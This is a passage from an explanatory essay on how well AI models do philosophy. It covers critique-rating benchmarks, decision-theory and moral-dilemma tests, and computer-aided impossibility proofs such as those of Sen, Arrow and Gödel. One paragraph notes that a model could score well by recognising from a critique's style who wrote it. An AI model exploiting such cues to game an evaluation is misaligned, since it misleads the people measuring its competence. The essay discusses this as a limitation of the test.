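| Oesterheld (209 critiques) | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner (127) | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen (103) | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 differed from Cooper 28% to 50% more than her colleagues did. Cooper and her colleagues conclude that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

They also had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself. The raters' average distances from the group's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169.

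Most large disagreements between raters came from different readings of a text, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is some support for the hope that people can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't restrict people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it's odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper rated this critique 0.35, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters acknowledged that their own intuitions influenced their ratings of arguments like this, and much of ethics consists of such arguments.

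Four of the six raters also co-wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more. Ranking models against human ratings also cannot show that a model judges better than the raters. If a model noticed a flaw that Cooper had missed, the scoring would count its better judgement as an error.

A model could also score well by recognising from a critique's style who wrote it, because the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Several small models did no better than chance, which suggests that these clues are not easy for a model to exploit unless it is told about them, but more capable models may have noticed them. The researchers deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, which probably made the test harder for those models than a random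 sample would have been.

The paper's ranking ends with models from the summer of 2025. Since then the dataset has grown into a benchmark called LMCA. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, which is still only about 1.5 ratings per critique. LMCA scores are correlations with expert ratings, so they can't be compared with GPT-5's 0.080 to measure progress since 2025.

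### Extended reasoning

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers have built this ability largely through training with verifiable rewards, and it helps a great deal in mathematics. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it.

| Model or pair | Ranking error without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
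| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, far smaller than the margins of error. The researchers' best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, the result is direct evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that transfer is only partial.

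There are reasons to doubt it. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning wrote some reasoning before giving a rating. The comparison was therefore between more reasoning and less, and some critiques may not need more than a paragraph of reasoning.

The researchers also compared each Claude model with itself, with extended reasoning switched on or off. If practice at mathematics had made the whole model better at judging arguments, both settings would have benefited, and the comparison would not have shown the improvement. The Qwen and Mistral pairs are more informative because the two models in each pair were trained separately. The reasoning model did better in three of those four pairs, but never by more than 0.015.

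OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern. In April 2025 the company released o3, which always reasons at length, within two days of GPT-4.1, which does not. o3 had a ranking error of 0.094, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1. The smaller o4-mini also beat GPT-4.1 mini, 0.104 to 0.128. These models may differ in other ways, so something else could explain the results. A proper test would give one copy of a model extra training on mathematics, give another copy the same amount of training on something irrelevant, and compare their ratings.

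### Newcomb-like problems

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, includes many questions that have correct answers. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of such questions in 2024, focusing on problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent has done.

Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. The copies make the same choice 90% of the time.

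Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect to happen, given that it takes that action. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $0 = $2.70, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40, so the agent should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, the agent evaluates an action only by what the action causes. The agent's choice has no effect on its copy, and defecting pays more whatever the copy does, so the agent should defect.

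DTBench, the current version of the dataset, separates questions that have correct answers, such as which theory recommends cooperating, from those with no agreed answer, such as whether the agent really should cooperate. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Guessing would score 40% on the first group, and the dataset's creators believe a perfect judge would score at or close to 100%.

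The first group therefore tests the checkable part of a philosophical subject, as do Claude's attempts at formal philosophy proofs. A model with a perfect score could work out what every theory recommends and still not know which theory to follow. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparable test for law. Judges with the same statutes and precedents may reach different decisions because they disagree about what law is, and the test checks whether models understand such views and can apply them.

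Answers to the attitude questions show a pattern. In the 2024 study, as the blog post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* summarises it, models that did better on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests, were also more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The post's author then tried models from early 2026 and, as the title announces, found that they all took one box. Anthropic found the same association between capability and sympathy for evidential decision theory when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

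The blog post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. This theory tells an agent to choose as though it were deciding for every copy of its own reasoning, so it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Its supporters are concentrated on the forum LessWrong, while philosophers were split over the problem in Bourget and Chalmers's survey. Better reasoners may recognise that taking one box is right, but unanimity on a question that divides experts looks more like an effect of training. Models share much of their training text, and online forums discuss these problems at length.

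Other experiments confirm that training can change these attitudes. After researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in situations resembling the two-copies problem, 24 of its 130 attitude answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to dislike financial risk. All four also became somewhat less sympathetic to evidential decision theory, while their conceptual reasoning stayed about the same. Both changes may be reasonable responses to the training. But if a model's view on a disputed question can change while its competence stays the same, the view is poor evidence of competence.

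A tester can also look for inconsistency, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers. Kundu and colleagues told nine models they were playing a game like the one above against another agent and gave them a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, as evidential decision theory would suggest. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. Neither theory can easily justify that pattern, although the exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten trials at each level.

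Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were just random noise. Models can let irrelevant details influence their verdicts, as did the philosophers who read about runaway boxcars.

### Moral dilemmas

In 2025 Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with rubrics written by philosophers. Strong models scored only about 60–75%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute much of the shortfall to the rubrics and to how the models were asked for answers.

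They first asked models to write rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's rubrics covered 88% of the philosophers' rubrics, although its essays on the same dilemmas had scored only 68%. A model writing an essay has to select and organise its points, so it may leave out some that it could list in a rubric.

Zhu and Lazar then examined whether the philosophers had followed the benchmark's own instruction that each criterion should fit most good answers. They judged 44% of the criteria too specific and had them rewritten. The average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

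This is less encouraging than it sounds, because Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the rewritten test, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2%. It seems more likely that the test mainly measures something the two models have in common, such as knowing which considerations people usually raise, than that a very small model reasons about morality almost as well as a leading one. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that the rubric method cannot test whether a recommendation is consistent with the reasons given for it. In addition, GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models scored with the new rubrics.

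Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers'. Most of the extra considerations were advice about how to analyse a dilemma, such as framing it fairly or separating facts from assumptions. If we count only consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models had 1,448 unique items and the philosophers had 1,330.

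No philosophers wrote essays to be marked under the same rubrics, so neither the original nor the revised scores show whether models are better or worse than people. There is also evidence that models share human weaknesses. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Imitations and impressions

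An early experiment tested whether a model could pass for a particular philosopher. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from among four by the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked correctly about half the time, well above the one in five expected from guessing but well below what the researchers had predicted. Ordinary readers did little better than chance at a similar task. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026) includes the experiment in its survey of language models in research.

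GPT-3 is now a very old model, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It measured how closely the model's answers resembled Dennett's, and a model can sound like Dennett without having a good argument. The experts' mistakes show only that a weak model's short answers could look right to people who knew Dennett's work well. This is a reason to be cautious about judging today's far more fluent models by reading a few of their answers.

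People who know philosophy can consider a whole conversation and not just a rating, so their impressions are still useful. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models' philosophical answers are better than most undergraduates' but worse than those of doctoral students or professional philosophers. This is one writer's impression, without blind marking, and it may be out of date within months. But it compares models with people, which none of the moral-reasoning scores do.

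### The comparison with mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that the best Tier 4 score had risen from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. FrontierMath's makers corrected the test between the two scores, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, but this can account for only a small part of the increase.

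This result can't be compared directly with GPT-5's ranking error to judge whether models are better at mathematics than at philosophy. In the summer of 2025, the best models solved about one in twenty Tier 4 problems, while GPT-5's ranking error was already less than half that of random ratings and approaching the level of disagreement among experts. Taken at face value, those scores would have suggested that models were much better at philosophy than at mathematics.

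The scores depend on how hard each test is. FrontierMath contains problems that would take specialists a long time, while the philosophical test requires a judgement that an expert makes in a few minutes. Solving a problem is also different from rating someone else's argument. A model that can tell which of two objections to utilitarianism is better may be unable to think of a good one.

FrontierMath and the rated critiques also differ in the best performance they can measure. A model gets credit on FrontierMath for solving a problem no human could solve, because the answer key doesn't depend on who solves it. On the rated critiques, the best possible score is perfect agreement with the raters. If models surpassed every living philosopher, their ranking error could not show it and might even increase.

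To test whether models lag further behind people in philosophy than in mathematics, researchers would have to compare models with people in both subjects. Examiners could mark essays by undergraduates, doctoral students, professional philosophers and models without knowing who wrote them, and researchers could set mathematics problems for models and for people at the same career stages. Bentham's Bulldog's impression and the FrontierMath results together suggest that models would rank lower in philosophy, but the impression may predate some of the models that produced those results. The essays would still need examiners whose marks could be trusted.

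## Philosophy by formal proof

The argument for a lag mostly doesn't cover philosophy done by formal proof. A philosophy proof formally derives a philosophically significant conclusion from stated axioms, and a proof checker can verify every step. AI systems are strong at formal work. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* quotes mathematicians on an unreleased OpenAI model that disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, whose commentary OpenAI had solicited, thought no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

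In 2026 one writer who expects AI to be bad at most philosophy nevertheless concluded that AI systems might write useful philosophy proofs long before they have good philosophical judgement. The writer thought they would not need to be superintelligent to do this, and gave four theorems as examples of what such proofs can achieve.

### Four theorems

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s about choosing between gambles. Suppose Ann's preferences satisfy four axioms:

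- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she still does when each is combined with the same chance of the same third thing.

It follows that every outcome has a number, its utility, such that Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Say she likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and likes tea for certain exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. Coffee, tea and water can then have utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. If she obeys the axioms, she must prefer an even chance of coffee or tea (expected utility 0.85) to an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water (expected utility 0.8).

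John Harsanyi, another economist, applied this to whole societies in 1955. Suppose everyone's preferences satisfy the four axioms, and a social planner ranks outcomes on everyone's behalf. The planner accepts the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Harsanyi proved that if the planner's preferences also satisfy the four axioms, the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. This is a version of utilitarianism, although philosophers dispute whether these utilities measure welfare.

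A commenter supplied the condition on the planner, which the writer's summary had left out. Much of the disagreement about the theorem concerns that condition. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally badly, and the planner thinks giving it to either would be equally good. Under the axioms, tossing a coin for the kidney is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Someone who thinks the coin toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance, has preferences that break the fourth axiom, so Harsanyi's conclusion does not follow for that person.

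In 2000, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a result in population ethics. Any theory that ranks every population by welfare alone and meets three modest conditions must accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The first is the conclusion of Parfit's argument, that enough lives barely worth living are better than any flourishing population. The second is that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. The third is that adding miserable people can be better than adding happy people. Ranking populations by average welfare leads to the third conclusion. If ten people have a welfare of 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75.

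Amanda Askell's 2018 result concerns worlds with infinitely many people. She assumed the Pareto principle and the rule that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Her third axiom allows the people in a world to change places. Her fourth requires that if two pairs of worlds differ only in who is who, both pairs get the same ranking. The table gives a small example of why these assumptions cause trouble. Each group in it has infinitely many members.

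| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | happy | unhappy | unhappy |
| World 2 | unhappy | happy | happy |
| World 3 | unhappy | happy | unhappy |
| World 4 | happy | unhappy | happy |

Suppose World 1 is at least as good as World 2. In World 2, infinitely many people are worse off than in World 1 and infinitely many are better off. World 4 differs from World 3 in the same way, so the two pairs differ only in the identities of the people, and World 3 must be at least as good as World 4. But World 2 is better than World 3, because group C is happier and nobody is worse off, and World 4 is better than World 1 for the same reason. World 1 would therefore be better than itself. Splitting group A in two gives the same contradiction if World 2 is at least as good as World 1. So neither world is better, nor are they equally good, which means they can't be compared. Under Askell's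 axioms, this is true of a great many infinite worlds.

None of these proofs is especially hard as mathematics. The writer notes that mathematics undergraduates routinely have to produce harder ones, and says the hard part is finding a set-up that leads to something new.

### Two people and one book

Arrhenius's result is an impossibility theorem, a proof that a set of individually attractive axioms cannot all hold. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved another that is short enough to give in full. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a common complaint about majority voting. If you want pink walls in your house, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen's version of this idea of personal liberty is very weak. It requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes,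 meaning that society ranks the outcome that person prefers above the other.

He combined liberty with two other conditions. The first, a mild form of the Pareto principle, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must rank the preferred outcome higher. The second is that the method for combining people's preferences must work whatever those preferences are, and must always leave at least one outcome that society does not rank below any other.

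Sen's example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom Econlib calls Mr Prude and Mr Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
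| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. He prefers that nobody does, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

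Society therefore ranks "nobody" above "Prude", "Prude" above "Lewd", and "Lewd" above "nobody". Whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher.

The proof must also cover other ways of assigning the two pairs. If both people have the final say over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it. If the pairs have no outcome in common, let one person decide between w and x and the other between y and z. Suppose the first prefers w to x, the second prefers y to z, and both prefer x to y and z to w. Society then ranks w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. Each person's preferences are still consistent, since the first ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst and the second ranks them x, y, z, w.

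The proof shows that nobody can consistently accept all of Sen's conditions, but it doesn't show which one to give up, and economists and philosophers have tried several. In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2019) limit personal liberty. One of their solutions gives people the final say only when their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. Some followers of John Stuart Mill restrict the Pareto principle instead. They use it to choose a code of rights, then apply it only to choices that comply with the code. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a similar conflict between fairness and the Pareto principle, but they kept the principle and took the conflict as a reason to doubt fairness. A proof checker would accept all of this reasoning, which would give us no reason to prefer one conclusion over the others.

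### Theorems found by computer

Computers were helping to prove impossibility theorems well before language models could. The best known of these theorems, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, is about combining group members' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. Arrow wanted the method to meet two conditions. If every member ranks one option above another, the group ranking should too. And the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how members rank those two, so opinions of tea can't affect whether coffee ranks above water. He proved that the only methods satisfying both conditions make one member a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's.

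*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) uses a computer to prove the smallest interesting case of Arrow's theorem, with two people and three options. Each person can rank the options in 6 ways, which makes 36 combinations of rankings. A method assigns one of 6 group rankings to each combination, so there are 6^36 possible methods, about 10^28, which is too many for any computer to examine. Tang and Lin's program built a method one combination at a time and backed up as soon as the partial method broke a condition. In less than a second it found the only two methods that satisfy both conditions, and each makes one of the two people a dictator.

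Tang and Lin extended the result to larger groups by hand. They showed how to turn any method without a dictator for four options into one for three, by putting a suitable option at the bottom of every ranking and then ignoring it. They also showed how to turn one for three people into one for two, by requiring two suitably chosen people always to agree. The same steps work for larger numbers, so any counterexample to Arrow's theorem could be reduced to one with two people and three options, which the computer had already ruled out. Tang and Lin proved Sen's theorem in the same way, checking the cases with three and four outcomes.

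They also found a new result. When they dropped the condition about unanimous preferences, the program found only 94 methods out of 6^36, few enough to inspect by eye. Two made one person a dictator, and two always reversed one person's ranking. The other 90 nearly ignored the voters, since each produced at most two group rankings, which differed on only one pair of options. Tang and Lin guessed that something similar held for larger groups, and proved it.

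Other researchers have used SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of statements can be assigned true or false in a way that satisfies given constraints. Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, explain the method with a small theorem about voting. Three people vote to choose one of three options. An option that most of them rank first must win, and nobody should be able to get a better result by misreporting their preferences. For every combination of rankings and every option, they write a statement of the form "with these rankings, this option wins". The 216 combinations and three options give 648 statements, and 12,048 constraints express the requirements. The solver finds almost at once that no assignment of true and false satisfies them all.

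A second program then removes constraints until none of the remaining ones can go without making the rest consistent. Only nine remain in this example, and they translate into an argument a person can follow. Say that Ann's order is film, museum, park, Ben's is museum, film, park, and Cal's is park, film, museum. Begin with a variant in which Ben prefers the park to the film:

- If the film won, Ben could pretend to like the park best. He and Cal would then be a majority for the park, which he prefers to the film.
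- If the park won, Ann could pretend to like the museum best and, with Ben, get the museum, which she prefers to the park.

So the museum must win the variant. With Ben's real order, if the film or the park won, Ben could report the order from the variant and get the museum, his favourite. If the museum won, Cal could join Ann in putting the film first and get the film, which he prefers to the museum. No option can win, so no voting rule meets both requirements.

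Geist and Peters extended this result to more options. The only way they knew to extend it to more voters was to rely on a stronger theorem that others had already proved.

*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) automated the search for theorems as well as the proofs. The paper is about how to rank sets of possible outcomes when someone has no idea which outcome in a set they will get. One plausible axiom is that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Another is that adding the same new outcome to two sets should not reverse their order. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg had proved in 1984 that no ranking satisfies both axioms when there are six or more outcomes.

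Geist and Endriss collected 20 axioms from the literature and tested their roughly one million combinations for up to eight items. This made nearly 8.5 million cases, but the program could skip many of them because, for instance, if three axioms conflict, any larger set that includes them conflicts too. The search took roughly a day and found 84 impossibility theorems, counting only those from which no axiom can be dropped. Geist and Endriss had also proved that for axioms of a certain logical form, which included all 20, any conflict that arises for a small number of items persists for every larger number, so they did not have to extend the 84 results one by one.

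Some of the 84 were already known and some followed easily from known results, but others were new. One of the new ones concerned axioms that three economists had claimed in 2000 were consistent. Another economist corrected a mistake in their work in 2003 but didn't notice that the axioms contradicted each other.

Social choice specialists Chatterjee and Arunava Sen assessed both projects in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014). They did not consider the new proofs of old theorems the most interesting part, because other proofs already existed and some of them explain more. But they thought nobody could have guessed Tang and Lin's new theorem without a computer, and called some of the new results "quite striking". They also noted that the approach is unlikely to help with problems that have no finite small case, such as those involving randomisation or goods that can be divided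 into any amount.

That excludes a lot of philosophy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Harsanyi's both concern gambles with any probability, and Askell's concerns infinite worlds, so a search like Geist and Endriss's could not have found them without substantial changes. Programs that only check proofs are less limited in this way, but somebody has to write the proof first. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes how Tobias Nipkow and Freek Wiedijk each wrote out published proofs of Arrow's theorem in enough detail for a program to check.

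### Gödel's argument for God

Researchers have also used computers to examine a much older kind of philosophy. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel circulated notes for a proof that God exists, a descendant of medieval arguments that derive God's existence from the definition of God. He called certain properties "positive", defined a godlike being as one with every positive property, and derived from a few axioms that such a being necessarily exists. The logician Dana Scott wrote a slightly different version. In the 2010s, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated both versions into a language that theorem provers could process.

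The provers confirmed that Scott's conclusion follows from his axioms, but one of them showed that Gödel's own axioms contradict each other, which apparently nobody had noticed. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings with it all the thing's other properties, but he left out the requirement that the thing have the essence itself. This lets in the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have that property, so "whatever has it also has this other property" is true for any other property, and it counts as an essence of everything. Gödel defined a thing as necessarily existing if each of its essences must be a property of something. His axioms imply that such a thing is possible, so they also imply that something could be different from itself.

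Scott's version includes the missing requirement, and the computer showed that his axioms are consistent. It also confirmed that they imply that everything true is necessarily true, a consequence the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in the 1980s. Under these axioms, for example, your breakfast this morning could not have been different. Most people would rather reject an axiom than accept that, but the computer's output doesn't identify which axiom to reject or show whether necessary existence is a "positive" property.

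### Three proofs by Claude

The writer who argued for philosophy proofs also asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, each with different guidance about what to look for. The writer checked their correctness only quickly and was mostly unimpressed.

| What Claude set out to prove | The writer's verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain which moral theory is right does not provide an escape from Arrhenius's theorem | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
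| A theory that values both total welfare and attention to the people with the most serious complaints either ranks some options in a circle or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of a complaint does all the work |
| No AI agent can satisfy five reasonable requirements for behaving well | Uninteresting, because it is a trivial special case of Sen's theorem |

Claude noticed, without further prompting, that its result about complaints depended only on the definition and that its result about AI agents was a special case of a known result. A good graduate student would have noticed this too, but would probably then have looked for a different theorem.

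The commenter who had supplied Harsanyi's missing condition thought the proofs were bad because Claude had added almost nothing to Arrhenius's theorem. The theorem already covers every theory that ranks all populations consistently, including any consistent ranking that someone unsure which theory is right makes by combining several. Giving up consistent ranking doesn't help much, because Arrhenius later proved versions of the theorem that don't require it.

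The proof about uncertainty also included an axiom about agreement between theories but never used it. Claude came close to admitting this, then tried to argue that the axiom mattered, and finally conceded that the result held without it. The commenter took this wavering as a sign that the model had not used extended reasoning. In the proof about complaints, one axiom applied to populations that differ "by at most some fixed bounded amount". Any two finite populations differ by some bounded amount, so the axiom might cover every pair or only very similar ones. The axiom also contained an "e.g.", but examples cannot define an axiom's scope.

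Existing tools would have caught some of these problems. In Geist and Peters's method, the program that removes unnecessary constraints would have removed the agreement axiom, and no proof checker would accept an "e.g." in an axiom. A comparison with published theorems might have ruled out the special case of Sen's theorem. The writer proposed a similar check, in which many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another model discards those that only restate known results. But such filtering would not have made the remaining proofs interesting.

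The commenter expected models to be good at formal philosophy, since they had become so good at mathematics, and was surprised by how bad they were. They were bad at inventing proofs, following arguments, finding counterexamples and even understanding what a philosophical view implies. The commenter was not sure why, but suggested two possible reasons. The first is that developers can't use verifiable-reward training on philosophy as they can on mathematics, though the commenter expected mathematical skill to carry over more than it did. The second is that models' training text contains little bad mathematics but a lot of bad philosophy.

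One person's experience and three quick sessions are not much evidence, and a stronger model, or the same one with more time to reason, might do considerably better. Still, the commenter's examples suggest another possible explanation. Claude's worst mistakes were in deciding what to assume and how to state it. Mathematics problems usually come with precise definitions, so training on them gives a model much more practice at proving than at turning a loose idea into an axiom.

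### What a proof checker cannot mark

Writing a philosophy proof involves choosing axioms, formalising them faithfully, deriving the conclusion, and judging whether the result is interesting and what follows from it. Developers could automate the reward for derivation by having a model write its proofs in a formal language and rewarding each one that a proof checker accepts. As long as the statement to be proved stays fixed, the model cannot earn that reward with an invalid proof, however persuasive. So there is little reason to expect AI to lag at derivation for long.

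People chose the axioms in all of the computer searches above. Geist and Endriss's program tested about a million combinations, but every axiom came from earlier papers by economists. Sen's main contribution was to see that a very weak condition could express an idea as broad as personal liberty and still cause a conflict. A language model can also propose any number of axioms. To reward it for good ones, someone would have to judge whether each axiom is attractive. People would base that judgment on their verdicts about particular cases, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found to depend on wording and order.

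Formalising is easier to check, though not completely. A program can detect that a set of axioms is contradictory, as one did for Gödel's, or that it implies something its author never intended. But an axiom can be consistent, have no strange consequences, and still fail to express the intended idea. Some of Sen's critics say this about his condition on liberty, which gives someone the final say over society's ranking of two outcomes. They argue that having a right to read a book instead means being free to choose whether to read it. This is a conceptual disagreement about what liberty is, and putting it into symbols does not settle it.

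Judging whether a theorem is interesting depends partly on facts that a model could look up, such as whether anyone has proved it before, and partly on what people find surprising or important. Tang and Lin's new theorem interested Chatterjee and Sen because it changed their understanding of why Arrow's theorem is true. Recognising that requires knowing how specialists understood Arrow's theorem before. AI systems may well learn to predict specialists' reactions, since specialists can at least rate the results. They would then be good at finding theorems that interest today's experts.

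Judging what to conclude from a theorem is the part of this work that a program is least able to mark. Anyone who wants a consistent view after an impossibility theorem has to give up at least one of its axioms, so a theorem with five axioms leaves at least five options. Even an exhaustive search can leave many possibilities open. Geist and Endriss's search ruled out 312,432 combinations of axioms, about 30% of the total, but left more than 700,000 that are consistent for up to eight items.

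Ruling out combinations is still useful. Someone who believed two of the axioms in Kannai and Peleg's theorem would learn that they had to change their mind, which they might never have discovered by arguing. If AI systems could easily produce such theorems for population ethics, people would waste less time defending inconsistent positions. They could also see how many others each principle conflicts with, and treat that as weak evidence about what to give up. The evidence is weak because a true principle may conflict with many popular false ones.

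### How much philosophy consists of proofs

The value of this approach also depends on how common philosophy proofs are. The writer thought few exist and took this as a sign that they are hard to write, or at least hard to think of. If so, a machine that can try thousands of set-ups might find many that people have missed.

The commenter disagreed, guessing that perhaps 10% of papers in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments, contain a proof. That would mean at least hundreds of new proofs each year, though the figure presumably includes short proofs of minor points as well as theorems like Arrhenius's. If the guess is roughly right, philosophers already produce many proofs without much help from machines, but important ones are scarce. Better judgement about which proofs to look for would help more with that than a larger number of proofs.

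The commenter also observed that every valid argument is in a sense a proof once someone has spelled it out. By that standard, a proof checker could verify much of philosophy. But it would accept valid arguments for either answer to the population question, where the dispute is about the premises.

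## Training methods that do without known answers

Developers cannot use a proof checker to decide which premises to accept. But a system might learn to choose premises well without anyone grading its choices, either as a side effect of other training or because developers find an indirect way to reward good choices. Either would undermine the argument for a lag, which depends on the assumptions that skill gained on checkable tasks transfers only partly and that nothing else can replace reliable grading.

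### Competence by default

Developers may not have to do anything special if philosophical skill comes with general reasoning, as it did in human evolution. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people know many things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with fossils already in the ground. If people can know such things, developers could plausibly copy whatever makes this possible into AI systems.

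But these examples are easier than the population question. Almost everyone gives the same answers to them, so a model can learn the answers from text. Bentham's Bulldog also gives some less obvious examples, such as the claim that it is a mistake to judge populations by average welfare. But anyone who doubts that people can tell right answers from wrong ones in philosophy will also doubt that people know this claim is true.

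A more serious objection is that better reasoning may bring only consistency. Suppose a system starts with four beliefs:

- A pig's pain doesn't matter.
- A human infant's pain matters a great deal.
- Equal pain matters equally, whoever feels it.
- Pigs can feel as much pain as infants.

These beliefs can't all be true. If the system is least sure that equal pain matters equally, it will drop that belief and go on ignoring pigs. If it is least sure that a pig's pain doesn't matter, it will start to care about pigs. Either way, its beliefs become consistent. A more intelligent system would notice the conflict sooner, but its choice would still depend on how confident it was in each belief at the start. In physics, by contrast, a system with a bad starting theory will eventually make a prediction that fails.

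Bentham's Bulldog hopes that the intuitions that make a system accurate on checkable subjects will also serve it well on other subjects, but finds either outcome plausible.

### What transfers from mathematics

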